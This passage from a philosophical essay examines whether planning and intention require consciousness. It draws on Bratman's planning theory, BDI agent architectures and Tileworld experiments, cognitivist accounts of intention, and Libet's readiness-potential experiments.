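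2. The opportunity analyser responds to changes in the world by proposing options that need not serve any existing plan, such as a way to avoid a new threat.
3. The compatibility filter compares all these options with the adopted plans and blocks any that conflict with them.
4. The filter override checks the options at the same time for signs of importance. If a blocked option triggers the override, the agent considers it after all, along with the part of the plan it conflicts with.
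5. The deliberation process weighs the remaining options against each other and adds the result to the agent's plans, which then constrain the next round.

The filter has to use much less computation than deliberation, or it would save nothing. It can therefore be crude. For example, it might check only whether an option overlaps in time and place with something the agent already intends to do. Such a filter will sometimes pass options that conflict with the plan and block others that don't.

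Bratman and colleagues illustrate the override with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computers. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty display by replacing its picture tube, and brings a new tube along. What happens next depends on what it finds and on how sensitive its override is:

| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Yes | It turns up the contrast and saves a tube |
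| The old tube can be repaired | Yes | Repair is slightly better, but deciding costs more than it saves |
| The old tube can be repaired but is nearly worn out | Yes | It keeps its plan, so the deliberation was wasted |
| A spare tube, worse than its own | No | It loses nothing |
| A spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | No | It misses a small gain |
| A spare tube, slightly better, but comparing would delay important work | No | It is right to carry on |

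No override could get all these cases right. To deliberate only when it would lead to a worthwhile change, an agent would already have to know what the change was, and then it could make the change without deliberating. A designer can therefore only look for a setting that works well on average in the agent's environment. This is Bratman's two-step answer about Nora's habits, applied to the design of agents.

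The 1988 paper does not specify the contents of the override. Cariani points out that specifying them is difficult, because an override that compared how desirable the options were overall would nearly duplicate deliberation. He proposes that the agent reconsider when a conflicting option is much better in some respect that the agent can check with almost no effort, such as price.

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures are program designs that represent beliefs, desires and intentions separately. According to *Planning Agents*, the first to run as a program was Georgeff and Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System of 1987.

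### Commitment in symbols

Other researchers wanted an exact definition of commitment. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), specified an agent's commitment by stating when the agent may drop a goal. Their central notion is a persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the definition, which in Cohen and Levesque's terms reads:

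P-GOAL(x, p) ≡ GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

In words, agent x has a persistent goal that p if it has the goal that p will be true later, believes that p is not true now, and will not give up the goal unless it first comes to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true (□ means "always").

Let p be "Nora has seen this dentist". Nora has the goal of making p true and believes that she hasn't seen him. When a colleague suggests lunch on Tuesday, she still believes that she hasn't seen him and that she can, so she must keep the goal. If she hears that he has retired for good, she may drop it. But if her tooth stops hurting, the definition requires her to keep the goal, although she no longer has any reason to go. Cohen and Levesque called this fanatical commitment. They also defined a relativised kind, which lets an agent give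 up a goal when some further condition no longer holds, so Nora's goal could depend on her tooth still hurting.

An intention to perform an action a is a persistent goal of a particular kind:

INTEND(x, a) ≡ P-GOAL(x, DONE(x, BEL(x, HAPPENS a)?; a))

The question mark stands for a test and the semicolon for "and then". The agent is committed to having done a immediately after believing it was about to do a. Suppose Nora intends to ring the surgery's doorbell but leans on it by accident while looking for the button. She has rung the bell without first believing she was about to, so she hasn't carried out her intention.

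Creel and colleagues report Munindar Singh's objection that, under Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention, nobody could intentionally ring the bell twice in a row. Just after the first ring, Nora believes she has rung it, and she can't have a persistent goal to bring about what she believes is already the case. They solve this by defining an intention to act partly by the outcome the agent expects. The second ring is meant to alert whoever is in earshot now, which the first could not do. According to *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020), none of the later BDI logics adopted Cohen and Levesque's definition, and they instead took intention as a basic notion.

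In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) treated intention as being as basic as belief and goal. They linked the three so that someone can intend to have a tooth filled, knowing that it will hurt, without intending the pain. They also distinguished three kinds of agent by when they give up an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives it up if it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded agent gives it up if it no longer has the goal.

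### Testing commitment in a simulated world

How committed an agent should be to its plans is partly an empirical question. *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot that earns points by pushing tiles into holes on a grid. Holes appear and disappear while the robot works, at a rate the experimenter controls.

Cariani explains how their agent used the 1988 design. The override compares only points, and passes a new hole to deliberation if it is worth more than the current one by some margin. Deliberation also considers distance. It divides a hole's points by the agent's distance from the hole plus twice the distance from the hole to each tile it needs. Suppose the margin is 20 points and the agent is heading for a 30-point hole four steps away, which needs one tile three steps from the hole. The value of this hole is 30 ÷ (4 + 6) = 3. A new 45-point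 hole would not trigger the override, because it is worth only 15 points more. A 60-point hole would, but if it is ten steps away and its nearest tile is ten steps from it, its value is only 60 ÷ (10 + 20) = 2, so the agent keeps to its plan.

In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents that reconsidered their plans at different rates. One kind deliberated at every tick of the clock, another after a fixed number of ticks, and a third only when it had finished what it was doing. Cariani reports that the third kind did best when the world changed slowly and the first when it changed very fast. A rough calculation shows why. If deliberating takes two ticks and each step takes one, an agent that deliberates once reaches a hole ten steps away after 12 ticks, but one that deliberates before every step needs 30. The extra 18 ticks are wasted when the world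 changes slowly, but when it changes fast, the agent that deliberates only once will often arrive after the hole has closed and miss others that have opened nearby.

Pollack later repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and could score more by matching the shapes of tiles and holes. *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports results for 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 ticks for each combination, or 7,854 runs in all. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate. The difference was small in the slowest world, grew as the world sped up, and then shrank again, and it was not statistically significant at the slowest or the fastest rate. Pollack's explanation is that in a slow world the agent has plenty of time to think, so saving thought helps little, while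 in a very fast one each missed opportunity matters more.

Both studies found that agents usually do better when they commit to their plans. In worlds that change very fast, Kinny and Georgeff found an advantage for constant reconsideration, but Pollack did not. Kinny and Georgeff's agents reconsidered at set intervals, whereas Pollack's used a filter with an override. We can't tell from either result how stubborn Nora should be, because nobody knows where an ordinary working week falls on the Tileworld's scale of how fast things change.

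### What the programs imply about consciousness

A program from 1990 that pushed tiles around kept a goal over time, ignored most of the options that conflicted with it, and reconsidered when something much better turned up. Few people would suppose that the program experienced anything as it did this. At least in this simple form, those jobs do not require experience.

Plans do seem to require a kind of availability. In the 1988 design, the means-end reasoner and the filter both use the store of adopted plans, and a plan that neither could access would be useless. The agent doesn't need to report its plans to anyone, so its plans have only part of the availability that Nora's plan has when she tells her colleague she can't make lunch.

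Representing an intention as one's own is a separate matter. Under one of Rao and Georgeff's axioms, an agent that intends something believes that it intends it. They included this axiom because it seemed intuitive, and they do not use it in their proofs that committed agents come to believe they have succeeded. Even where the axiom holds, the agent's belief about its intention need not be an experience.

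These programs may not really intend anything, but the point about the jobs would still hold. To conclude that planning requires consciousness, an objector would also have to show that no unconscious state could count as an intention. Bratman's theory gives little support for that claim, because it identifies intentions by what they do.

More importantly, a program can show only what is possible. A pocket calculator adds 47 and 38 without consciousness, but we can't infer from this whether a person doing the same sum is conscious of carrying the one. People may form and keep plans by conscious means even if other means would work. In his 1992 paper on stability, Bratman also separates the theory of reflective agents like us from the design of artificial planners. His rule that Nora must reconsider when it is obviously worthwhile belongs to the theory of reflective agents. He conjectures that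 for artificial planners it may be better to judge each case by the agent's general habits, without that exception.

Recent writers have applied the theory to newer systems. *Proactive AI* (2026) treats a conversational system's future messages as plans that persist but can be revised when something new happens. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly describes an AI agent's intention as a commitment that filters its later options. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which concerns agents modelled as decision processes, not language models, draws mainly on Bratman for its account of intention but explicitly leaves out beliefs and states of mind. These papers propose ways to design or describe artificial agents, so they add little to the Tileworld evidence about what planning requires.

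### Institutions that intend

Companies and courts also make plans, and most people doubt that they are conscious. In *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022), Bratman argues that such bodies can literally have intentions. He explains these intentions in terms of individuals' plans, drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's account of social rules. On his account, an institution has procedures for settling questions, which its members generally follow and many endorse as a shared policy. When following those procedures leads to a decision to do something, the institution intends to do it.

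Suppose three dentists own Nora's surgery and decide its business by majority vote. Two vote to open on Saturdays, one to earn more and the other to treat people who can't come during the week. The surgery now intends to open on Saturdays, so it has to find a receptionist and turn down a tenant who wants the rooms at weekends. Like Nora's intention, the surgery's poses problems about means and excludes options. But neither dentist's reason for voting is the surgery's reason, and the surgery may not have one.

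Bratman accepts this consequence. In a review of the book, Roth describes its notion of intention as "decoupled from reasons", so that institutions can be intentional agents without being rational subjects as individuals are. *Ontological Holism Without Mental Holism* adds that, on Bratman's view, institutions form only a limited range of mental states and can act for literally no reason. An institution therefore needs a procedure whose results its members treat as settled, but not a mind like a person's, in which each attitude belongs to a large network of others.

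*Bratman on institutional agency* objects that this basis is too thin to explain what evidence an institution has, what it believes, or the reasons for which it acts, all of which matter when we judge it. The objection also affects planning, since Bratman's norm that plans be consistent with beliefs cannot apply to a surgery that has no beliefs. Bratman allows institutions some beliefs, so the force of the objection depends largely on whether his account of those beliefs works.

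Even if it does, the surgery is weaker evidence than the Tileworld that planning can go on without consciousness. The surgery, which is a planner on Bratman's account, has no experiences of its own, but it is made up of people who do, including the dentists who vote and the receptionist who unlocks the door on Saturday.

### The challenge from reinforcement learning

The 2026 conference abstract *Plans, Planning, and Intention* disputes Bratman's description of planning, which everyone so far has assumed is correct. Its argument is based on reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from the outcomes of their choices. The abstract attributes to Bratman the claims that an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that it turns a person's reasoning from ends to means.

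In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, compares the results with what it expected, and adjusts the value it gives each action. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another, so it can simulate a series of actions before taking any of them. The abstract defines planning as this kind of simulation.

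Psychologists study it with two-stage tasks. Suppose that button A leads to a red room 70 per cent of the time and to a blue room otherwise, and that button B has the reverse odds. The best choice in the red room pays £8 on average, and the best in the blue room £4. Button A is then worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = £6.80, and button B £5.20. If the player learns that the blue room now pays £10, the values become £8.60 and £9.40, and a player with a model will switch to B without trying it first. People's choices in such tasks often show this sensitivity to later outcomes.

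If planning works this way, the player evaluates means and end together, because the value of pressing A depends on what it will probably lead to. She forms her intention with the plan or after it, rather than settling on an end first and then looking for means. Likewise, Nora would already have imagined the drive and the parking when she decided on Monday that the dentist was worth it.

A defender of Bratman can accept much of this. His theory doesn't require Nora to ignore means until she has chosen an end. In the 1988 design, the means-end reasoner proposes options for deliberation to weigh. The design doesn't specify how deliberation weighs them, so it could use simulation. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao, 2013) describes an agent that deliberates with a decision tree, which already sets out actions and their possible outcomes, and then forms intentions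 from the result.

The defender can also argue that simulating everything in advance soon becomes impossible, since ten decisions with three options each already give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences. If Nora's choice on Monday limits what she simulates on Thursday, it functions as an intention, whatever we call it. Otherwise, she has to start again each time. *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (2016) combines the two approaches in an agent that plans ahead with a model while holding intentions. If those intentions change much, the agent's current plan may no longer apply.

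I think the challenge succeeds against the view that people always choose an end first and only then consider how to reach it. But it doesn't show that intentions have no further role once people have chosen. In the two-stage tasks, the second choice follows the first almost at once, so the player has little need to hold a decision fixed while she does other things, as Nora must for four days.

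## Whether a planner must know its own plans, 1976–2026

During the four days Nora keeps her plan, she can tell anyone who asks where she will be at two on Friday. Bratman thinks that planners usually believe they will do what they plan but, like his absent-minded cyclist, can plan without believing it. Cognitivists about intention disagree, holding that intending to do something is, or at least involves, believing that one will do it. Gilbert Harman defended a version of this view in 1976, and David Velleman and Kieran Setiya later identified intentions with beliefs outright. If cognitivists are right, a planner must believe that she will do what she plans, and this can look like a requirement that her plans be conscious.

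### From norms of belief to norms of planning

According to *Why Cognitivism?*, Harman hoped that belief would distinguish intentions from hopes and wishes, since a person can hope for a free afternoon without believing that they will get one. He also hoped that it would bring practical and theoretical reasoning under one principle, because in both a person would be trying to make their beliefs more coherent.

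The simplest case is inconsistent plans. Nora plans to see the dentist, and also to collect a parcel at a time when she will still be in his chair. If intending involves believing, she believes that she will see the dentist, that she will collect the parcel, and that she won't do both, which cannot all be true. Philosophers already accept that beliefs should be consistent, so a cognitivist needs no separate norm to explain what is wrong with her plans.

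Means-end coherence takes more work. In a chapter published in 2009, Bratman compared two principles, which in simplified form are:

- For intention: if a person intends an end, and believes that she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, she must either intend the means or give up the end or the belief.
- For belief: if a person believes one thing, and believes that it is true only if a second thing is true, she must either believe the second thing or give up one of the first two beliefs.

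Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, shows how a cognitivist would try to derive the first principle from the second. His example is a trip to New York that requires an air ticket. Nora's plan has the same structure, because someone has to cover her desk on Friday and she knows that she won't arrange this by accident:

1. Nora intends to see the dentist on Friday.
2. She believes that she will see him only if she intends to ask a colleague to cover for her.
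3. Anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it. (This is the cognitivist's premise.)
4. So Nora believes that she will see the dentist. (From 1 and 3.)
5. So, as long as she keeps the beliefs in lines 2 and 4, she must believe that she intends to ask a colleague. (From the principle for belief.)
6. If she believes that she intends to ask a colleague, she does intend to.
7. So, as long as lines 1 and 2 remain true of her, she must intend to ask a colleague.

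Line 7 applies the principle for intention to Nora. But the principle for belief establishes only line 5, that she has a belief about her intention. To get from that belief to the intention itself, a cognitivist needs line 6, that Nora is right about what she intends. Setiya's own version has the same gap, because his requirements for belief and for intention differ only at the end. The requirement for belief is that the person believe she will take the means because she now intends to, while the requirement for intention is that she actually intend to take them.

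### Being wrong about what one intends

Suppose Nora plans to see the dentist, and the only colleague who could cover for her is someone she hates asking for favours. She believes she intends to ask him, and would say so, but whenever he walks past she finds something else to do. She doesn't actually intend to ask. She believes that she will see the dentist, that she will do so only if she intends to ask, and that she intends to ask. These beliefs are consistent, but her plan is incoherent because she doesn't intend something she thinks it requires.

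Setiya tried to close the gap by arguing that in this context a mistake about one's own intentions is itself a failure of theoretical rationality. Bratman and Brunero have argued that the gap remains. One reason to agree with them is that a false belief need not be irrational. If Nora has made many resolutions like this one and nearly always kept them, she may have good grounds for thinking that she has made another. Her planning has then gone wrong without violating the norms of belief.

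The philosopher Jay Wallace starts from a weaker link between intention and belief, but assumes more self-knowledge. On his view, someone who intends to do something must believe that it is possible. Nora intends to see the dentist, so she believes that she can. She also believes that she can do so only if she intends to ask a colleague. Wallace assumes that she is "minimally self-aware", so if she doesn't intend to ask, she believes that she doesn't. He concludes that in that case her beliefs are inconsistent.

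Brunero makes two objections. Someone can intend to go shopping this evening without knowing whether the only shopping centre in town is open, and so without believing that she can go. Nora's beliefs may also be consistent. She thinks it impossible to see the dentist without intending to ask someone. Even if she also believes that she doesn't yet intend to ask, she can consistently believe that she can see him, because there is still time to form the intention.

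Wallace's assumption about self-awareness would close the gap at line 6. If Nora didn't intend to ask, she would believe that she didn't, which would contradict the belief that line 5 requires. Rao and Georgeff's axiom that an agent believes it has the intentions it has is not enough, because the agent could also believe it has an intention that it lacks. A programmer could rule that out with another axiom, but how well people know their own intentions is a matter of fact, and they are sometimes wrong about them.

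### Bratman's alternative

Bratman's own explanation in 2009 doesn't depend on what Nora believes about her intentions. He held that the norms belong to a planning system that people use to control and coordinate what they do over time, and that a planner is "at least implicitly guided" by them. If Nora notices on Friday morning that nobody is covering her desk and starts looking for someone, she is following the norm of means-end coherence. She doesn't need to have thought about the norm, or even about her intention to see the dentist.

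Bratman can therefore say directly that Nora goes wrong in avoiding her colleague because her planning system has left out a necessary means, whatever she believes about it. But he then has to explain why norms of planning have any authority of their own. Brunero reports one suggestion of Bratman's, that intentions aim at "the coordinated control of action that achieves what is intended", much as beliefs are often thought to aim at truth. In his later work on self-governance, as Stone explains, Bratman argued that a person's attitudes can "speak for" her only if they form a reasonably coherent practical standpoint. Nora's do not, since she is set on going to the dentist and equally set on avoiding the conversation that would let her go.

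Brunero also objects to the cognitivist derivation on the ground that beliefs are subject to norms besides the one used at line 5. He argues that applying all of them gives the wrong answers about how a person may rationally escape incoherence. Nora, for example, may sensibly cancel her appointment because arranging cover is too much trouble. But the trouble is not in itself evidence that she won't see the dentist, so it would be an odd reason for dropping a mere belief that she will.

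### Intending what one doubts one will do

Line 3 is also open to dispute. Davidson's carbon copier intends to make ten copies without believing that he will. Brunero describes a man who intends to lift a heavy log off his porch but has no view about whether he will manage it. Harman held that people in such cases intend only to try. He pointed out that a golfer who sinks a difficult putt and says "I intended to make that" sounds boastful. But she would also sound odd if she said she had no intention of making it.

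Brunero argues that Harman's reply makes the belief thesis useless for the derivation. Suppose the man believes that he will lift the log only if he bends his knees, but doesn't intend to bend them. His plan is clearly flawed. Yet he can try to lift the log without bending his knees, as he did last time, when he failed. So if he intends only to try, his plan includes every means his end requires, and we can't criticise him for means-end incoherence.

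Velleman once suggested instead that "intend" has two senses, one for outcomes that the person regards as settled and one for goals that she pursues without regarding them as settled, and that only the first involves belief. This has the same drawback, because the man with the log ought to bend his knees whichever sense of "intend" applies to him. So the belief thesis can avoid the counterexamples only by covering fewer of the plans whose norms it was supposed to explain.

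### What are intentions for?

Velleman also had a positive reason for connecting intention with belief, since he thought intentions give people self-knowledge. *Practical Reflection* (1992), a review of his 1989 book of the same name, explains that people can get a true belief either by making the belief fit the facts or by making the facts fit the belief. Velleman thought people want to know themselves and satisfy this desire mainly in the second way, by doing what they expect to do.

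Ferrero (2008), in *What good is a diachronic will?*, describes how such a belief could move someone to act. Suppose that at half past one on Friday Nora's motives for leaving and for staying at her desk are about equally strong. If she already believes that she is going to the dentist, she will turn out to have known what she would do only if she goes. Her desire for self-knowledge is then an extra motive for going, and it is enough to make her go. On this account the belief doesn't have to overcome strong resistance, because it adds to motives that could have moved her anyway.

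In 2007 Velleman argued that Bratman had overlooked this function of intentions and raised three objections to an account based only on their usefulness for planning. *Two teleological creation myths* sets out all three.

One objection concerns spontaneous acts. Someone unexpectedly offers you a biscuit, and you decide to take it and do so at once. Your intention didn't carry forward any earlier deliberation, guide further planning or help anyone coordinate with you. Velleman says its purpose was to let you know what you were doing. *Two teleological creation myths* says this objection has real force, and looks for other practical uses, especially social ones, that intentions to act now might have. A defender of Bratman could also question whether there was any intention to explain. Bratman himself doubted that someone who catches a ball thrown without warning must have intended anything.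 But if he extended that doubt to every unplanned act, his theory would leave out a large part of what people do.

Velleman's second objection is that people sometimes settle a matter early when they seem to gain nothing by it. A voter has good reason to start thinking about the candidates some weeks before an election, because thinking takes time, but she need not decide until she is in the polling booth. Marking the ballot requires no preparation, and deciding early may make her less willing to reconsider. Velleman's explanation is that if her vote matters to her picture of herself, she will find it uncomfortable not to know how she will vote. Bratman's theory can allow for early decisions. It does not require them, but deciding early at least lets her stop thinking about the question, and a general habit of settling things in advance could be useful even if it sometimes brings no benefit.

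Ferrero thinks deciding in advance is valuable for a different reason, which is that it makes some activities possible. A driver who has picked one of two highways to a city can get there by staying in her lane and following the traffic. Someone building a stone arch must place each stone with the whole arch in mind, and if she leaves out the keystone, she ends up with a heap of stones. Playing a sonata is similar. For Ferrero, making such activities possible is the main benefit, and gains in efficiency or self-knowledge are secondary. His builder must keep the whole project in view, so her plan must be available to her, but he does not suggest that she must feel her intention.

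The third objection bears most directly on line 3. Velleman imagines that he intends to fly to Chicago next Tuesday, knowing that he often forgets trips he has planned. If he has no view about whether he will go, why must he buy a ticket he may well waste? Why should other people rely on his being there? And why shouldn't he also plan to have dinner at home that evening?

Brunero replies to each question. Means-end coherence requires the forgetful traveller to buy a ticket, drop the trip or change his mind about needing one, and dropping the trip may be sensible. Other people often plan around the chance that someone will fail. When a basketball player shoots, a teammate who knows what she intends gets into position for the rebound. A dinner reservation in case the trip falls through is a backup plan, which doesn't conflict with intending to go.

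Conflicting intentions would still be irrational, even for someone who isn't certain of success. Brunero imagines a farmer who grows five kinds of fruit and each day takes four of them, chosen at random, to market. A shopper who knows this has up to an 80 per cent chance of being able to buy any particular kind. She can reasonably intend to buy any one kind, but not all five. The example shows that plans can be criticized for inconsistency even when the planner doesn't believe she will succeed, but it doesn't explain why. Brunero admits that this is hard to explain and doesn't attempt it.

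*Two teleological creation myths* adds that Bratman never completely separated intention from belief. He thought that an intention normally supports the belief that one will carry it out. When it doesn't, the person can plan for both success and failure. She can't do this very often, because ten intentions that might each succeed or fail would give her 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to consider. So Velleman is right that planners must be able to predict most of what they will do, but this is a weaker requirement than having to believe that every intention will succeed.

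### Deciding without intending

More recently, Marušić and Schwenkler have argued in *Intending is Believing* that the right sort of belief is enough for an intention. A student who thinks "I am going to fail this exam" because she hasn't studied is making a prediction. If she thinks so because failing will impress someone she likes, she has an intention. She believes the same thing in both cases, but the reasoning that supports her belief differs. In the second case, her conclusion helps to make it true that she will fail, so she isn't trying to match a truth that is independent of her.

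They argue that this best explains several familiar facts. When someone asks Nora whether she will speak at a conference, she normally considers the reasons for going, not the evidence about what she tends to do. Her answer, "I'm going to speak", expresses both an intention and a belief. She also books a hotel in the host city, which makes sense if she believes she will be there.

*Why Cognitivism?* disputes the inference from how people state their intentions to the claim that intending includes believing one will act. A five-year-old who announces "I am going to be prime minister" may be expressing only a wish, and an unprepared student may say "I'm going to pass" to reassure himself, so the words alone do not prove that the speaker believes them. Even when someone does express an intention by making an assertion, the listener may only be inferring that the speaker expects to act, and that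 expectation need not be part of intending.

Sarah Paul, who has argued that people infer what they intend, describes a case where this inference would be wrong. Anna, a politician's wife, considers what her affair is doing to her reputation and her children, and decides to end it. But her passion for her lover and her loathing of her husband are so strong that she will never try. Paul suggests that Anna has decided to end the affair without forming an intention to end it.

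In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Clark takes the case to show that belief is necessary for intention but not sufficient. Anna believes that she will end the affair, since she will turn out to have been wrong if she doesn't, but she lacks the motivational state of being headed towards doing it. Clark compares intention to a planet, which must orbit a star even though the star is not part of it. Likewise, intending requires belief, but the belief is not part of the intention. Clark disagrees with Paul Grice, who thought that people notice their own willing and infer from it that they will act. Clark thinks that the belief comes with the decision and needs no such evidence.

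Schwenkler replies in *Intention as Belief* that Clark asks for too much and that Anna believes less than she seems to. Someone may decide to drive to the beach without knowing that the only bridge has long been closed. She certainly intends to go, yet it's hard to say that she was ever really going to get there. People can also hold a belief weakly. A man who says he trusts his friend but won't risk anything on it doesn't believe very strongly that the friend is trustworthy. If Anna happily buys tickets for a weekend away with her lover, her belief that she will end the affair was weak, and so was her intention.

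This reply works if we measure the strength of a belief partly by what the person is prepared to do about it. But that measure makes it harder to distinguish a practical belief from a belief combined with motivation, which is close to Clark's view.

Ratoff (2023), in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, goes further than Marušić and Schwenkler and treats practical reasoning as prediction from evidence. Nora has learned from experience that she acts to relieve pain, so she predicts that she will do something about her tooth. She then works out what is most likely to bring this about, and predicts that she will see a dentist. On Ratoff's view, both predictions are intentions. But people also predict things about themselves that they don't intend, such as offending their host at a party. Ratoff replies that evidence gives someone a reason for acting only if it is evidence about her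 ends or means and leads to the action in the right way. Davidson's causal theory required a phrase similar to "in the right way", which proved hard to explain.

Neither side has won general acceptance. Ally's doctoral thesis, *Action, Reason and Will* (2025), raises three problems for Bratman's theory and examines Velleman's attempt to understand agency as a way of knowing.

### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

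Even if cognitivists are right, it doesn't follow that plans must be conscious. Line 4 of the derivation requires only a standing belief that Nora will see the dentist, which she can have while asleep. Marušić and Schwenkler say that an intention need not come from any conscious or explicit deliberation. They care instead that Anscombe's question "Why?" applies to it.

Line 5 also requires a belief about the intention itself. Nora must represent the intention as her own, which is one of the things people mean when they call an intention conscious. But this too can be a standing belief, so she need not feel anything or think "I intend to ask a colleague". She may not even be able to report the belief. Someone may stop ordering supplies for her office because she expects to leave her job by the summer, weeks before she could tell anyone that she expects to leave.

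Recent psychology suggests the same conclusion. In *The Will*, which introduces his 2025 book, Carruthers notes that cognitive neuroscientists often study intentions under the name "prospective memory", meaning memory for things one still has to do. He describes intentions as "cold", meaning that they involve no feeling of their own. Ratoff suggests that his theory may follow from a model in which the mind constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors, and a person could report very few of the predictions in that model.

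Velleman's theory comes closest to requiring consciousness, because he thinks intentions relieve the discomfort of not knowing what one will do. The voter's belief about how she will vote could hardly do this unless she could report it or use it in her reasoning. But the requirement that the belief be available to her comes from his account of motivation, not from the claim that intending involves believing. Someone could accept that claim, and the derivation from line 1 to line 7, without accepting that people have a strong desire to know themselves.

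If Paul is right about Anna, consciously thinking that you will do something doesn't guarantee that you intend to do it, either. Anna consciously thinks she will end the affair. If a friend asked what she intended to do, her answer would be sincere and confident but, on his account, wrong.

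## Libet's experiments on the timing of decisions, 1983–2026

Benjamin Libet, a physiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, concluded that the brain can begin to carry out an intention before the person is aware of having it. In 1965, Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had discovered in Germany that when people move of their own accord, electrical activity at the scalp, called the readiness potential, builds up slowly for a second or more beforehand. Deciding to bend a finger rarely feels as if it takes that long, so Libet asked whether the conscious intention appears when the build-up starts or later.

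### The 1983 experiment

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, report results from five students, each of whom came to the laboratory for at least six sessions. A trial went like this:

1. The student lay back and looked at the centre of a small round screen. A spot of light began to circle its edge like the second hand of a clock, but went round in 2.56 seconds.
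2. She let the spot go round once. After that she flicked the fingers or wrist of her right hand whenever she felt like it. Most sessions included an instruction to "let the urge to act appear on its own", without planning when to move.
3. She noticed where the spot was when she first became aware of wanting to move.
4. Electrodes on her forearm recorded when the muscle became active, which counted as time zero. Electrodes on her scalp recorded the activity of her brain.
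5. A few seconds later she reported the position of the spot.

The spot took about 43 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to cross each of the clock face's sixty divisions. If a student reported wanting to move when the spot was at 20, and her muscle became active when it was at 25, her reported time was about 213 milliseconds before the movement.

A single readiness potential is too faint to pick out from the rest of the brain's activity. Libet therefore lined up the recordings of 40 movements at the moment the muscle became active and averaged the activity leading up to it. Activity unrelated to the movement is as likely to be positive as negative at any moment, so it tends to cancel out. If it typically measures 20 microvolts in one recording, it will measure about 20 ÷ √40, or 3 microvolts, in the average of 40, and a build-up of 10 microvolts will then be visible. The method yields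 one curve for each series of 40 movements, not a curve for each movement.

After each series the students said whether they had planned any of the movements in advance. Libet sorted the series by these answers and by the shape of the curve:

| Series of 40 movements | Number of series | Readiness potential begins | Reported wanting to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some planning ahead | 12 | 1,025 ms before movement | 233 ms before |
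| All spontaneous, usual curve | 20 | 535 ms before | 192 ms before |
| All spontaneous, late curve | 5 | 270 ms before | 183 ms before |

Planning ahead made the build-up start about half a second earlier but hardly changed the time at which students reported wanting to move. Most discussion concerns the twenty spontaneous series in the middle row, where the build-up began about 350 milliseconds before the reported wanting. In the last row, the gap is under 100 milliseconds when the start of the build-up is judged by eye, but more than 300 when it is calculated from the area under the curve.

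### From the timing to an unconscious decision

On the traditional view of the will, Libet (1999) writes, one would expect the conscious intention to come before the readiness potential or at its onset, and to command the brain to act. Haggard and Libet turn this into a test. If the conscious intention comes first, it could start the brain's preparation for the movement. If it comes second, it must be a consequence of brain activity, not the cause of it. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

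1. In spontaneous movements, the readiness potential begins about 350 milliseconds before the time at which people report wanting to move.
2. The onset of the readiness potential is the point at which the brain decides on the movement, or starts it.
3. People's reports are accurate enough to show that they had no conscious intention to move at that point.
4. A conscious intention that arises only after the movement has been started did not start it.

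It follows that something unconscious starts the movement, but not that the conscious intention has no effect. An event can be both a consequence and a cause, as a domino in the middle of a row is, so Haggard and Libet draw too sharp a contrast between the two.

Libet's conclusion in 1983 was narrower than many later summaries suggest. He held that the brain can begin a spontaneous act unconsciously, but that a person could still veto the movement in the 150 to 200 milliseconds between the conscious intention and the movement. Students in his experiment had reported urges to move that they suppressed. He also wrote that his evidence did not rule out conscious control of actions that people deliberate about beforehand.

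The reports in the third premise are hard to check, because only the student has access to her wanting to move. Libet tested her use of the clock in two other ways. When he gave her a faint pulse on the hand at random times, she reported it 47 milliseconds too early on average. When he asked her when she moved, she gave a time 86 milliseconds before her muscle became active. Errors of this size matter for the last row of the table but are too small to explain a gap of 350 milliseconds. Correcting for the pulse error widens the gap, because it moves the reported time of wanting closer to the movement.

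### An urge, or an intention nobody has noticed yet

The philosopher Alfred Mele rejects the second premise. In *Free Will and Neuroscience*, he notes that he has disputed Libet's claim that participants made their decisions when the readiness potential began. Brain activity half a second before a movement might reflect an urge to flex, or preparation that could lead to an intention but isn't one itself. The students who suppressed their urges had wanted to flex but had not settled on doing so.

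Libet's averaging adds to the doubt because it included brain activity only where a movement followed, a point Bayne (2024) credits to Mele in *Against Unconscious Volition*. Similar build-ups may often have occurred without a movement, and Libet's method would have missed all of them. If they are common, the build-up is unlikely to be an intention to move now, because such an intention normally leads to at least an attempt.

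Mele also asks how long an intention to flex immediately takes to move the muscle. If Libet's participants decided 550 milliseconds before the movement, their decisions took 550 milliseconds to have any effect. Haggard and Magno (1999) asked people watching a Libet clock to respond as fast as they could to a sound, and their muscles became active 231 milliseconds after it on average. That interval includes hearing the sound, so if they formed an intention in response to it, the intention took less than 231 milliseconds to reach the muscle. An intention that works equally fast in Libet's task would arise around the time when his participants said they first wanted to move.

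One weakness of the comparison is that people in a reaction-time experiment have already decided to flex at the sound, so the sound may set off the movement without their forming a new intention. They are also hurrying, unlike Libet's students. The figure of 231 milliseconds therefore shows that an intention need not take half a second to work, but an intention formed without hurry still might.

Mele took part in such an experiment and did not experience any urges, decisions or intentions to flex. He therefore began saying "now!" silently to himself and reported when he had said it. If other participants do the same, they are reporting the time of an event that the task led them to produce, and we may learn little from their reports about how people notice their intentions elsewhere.

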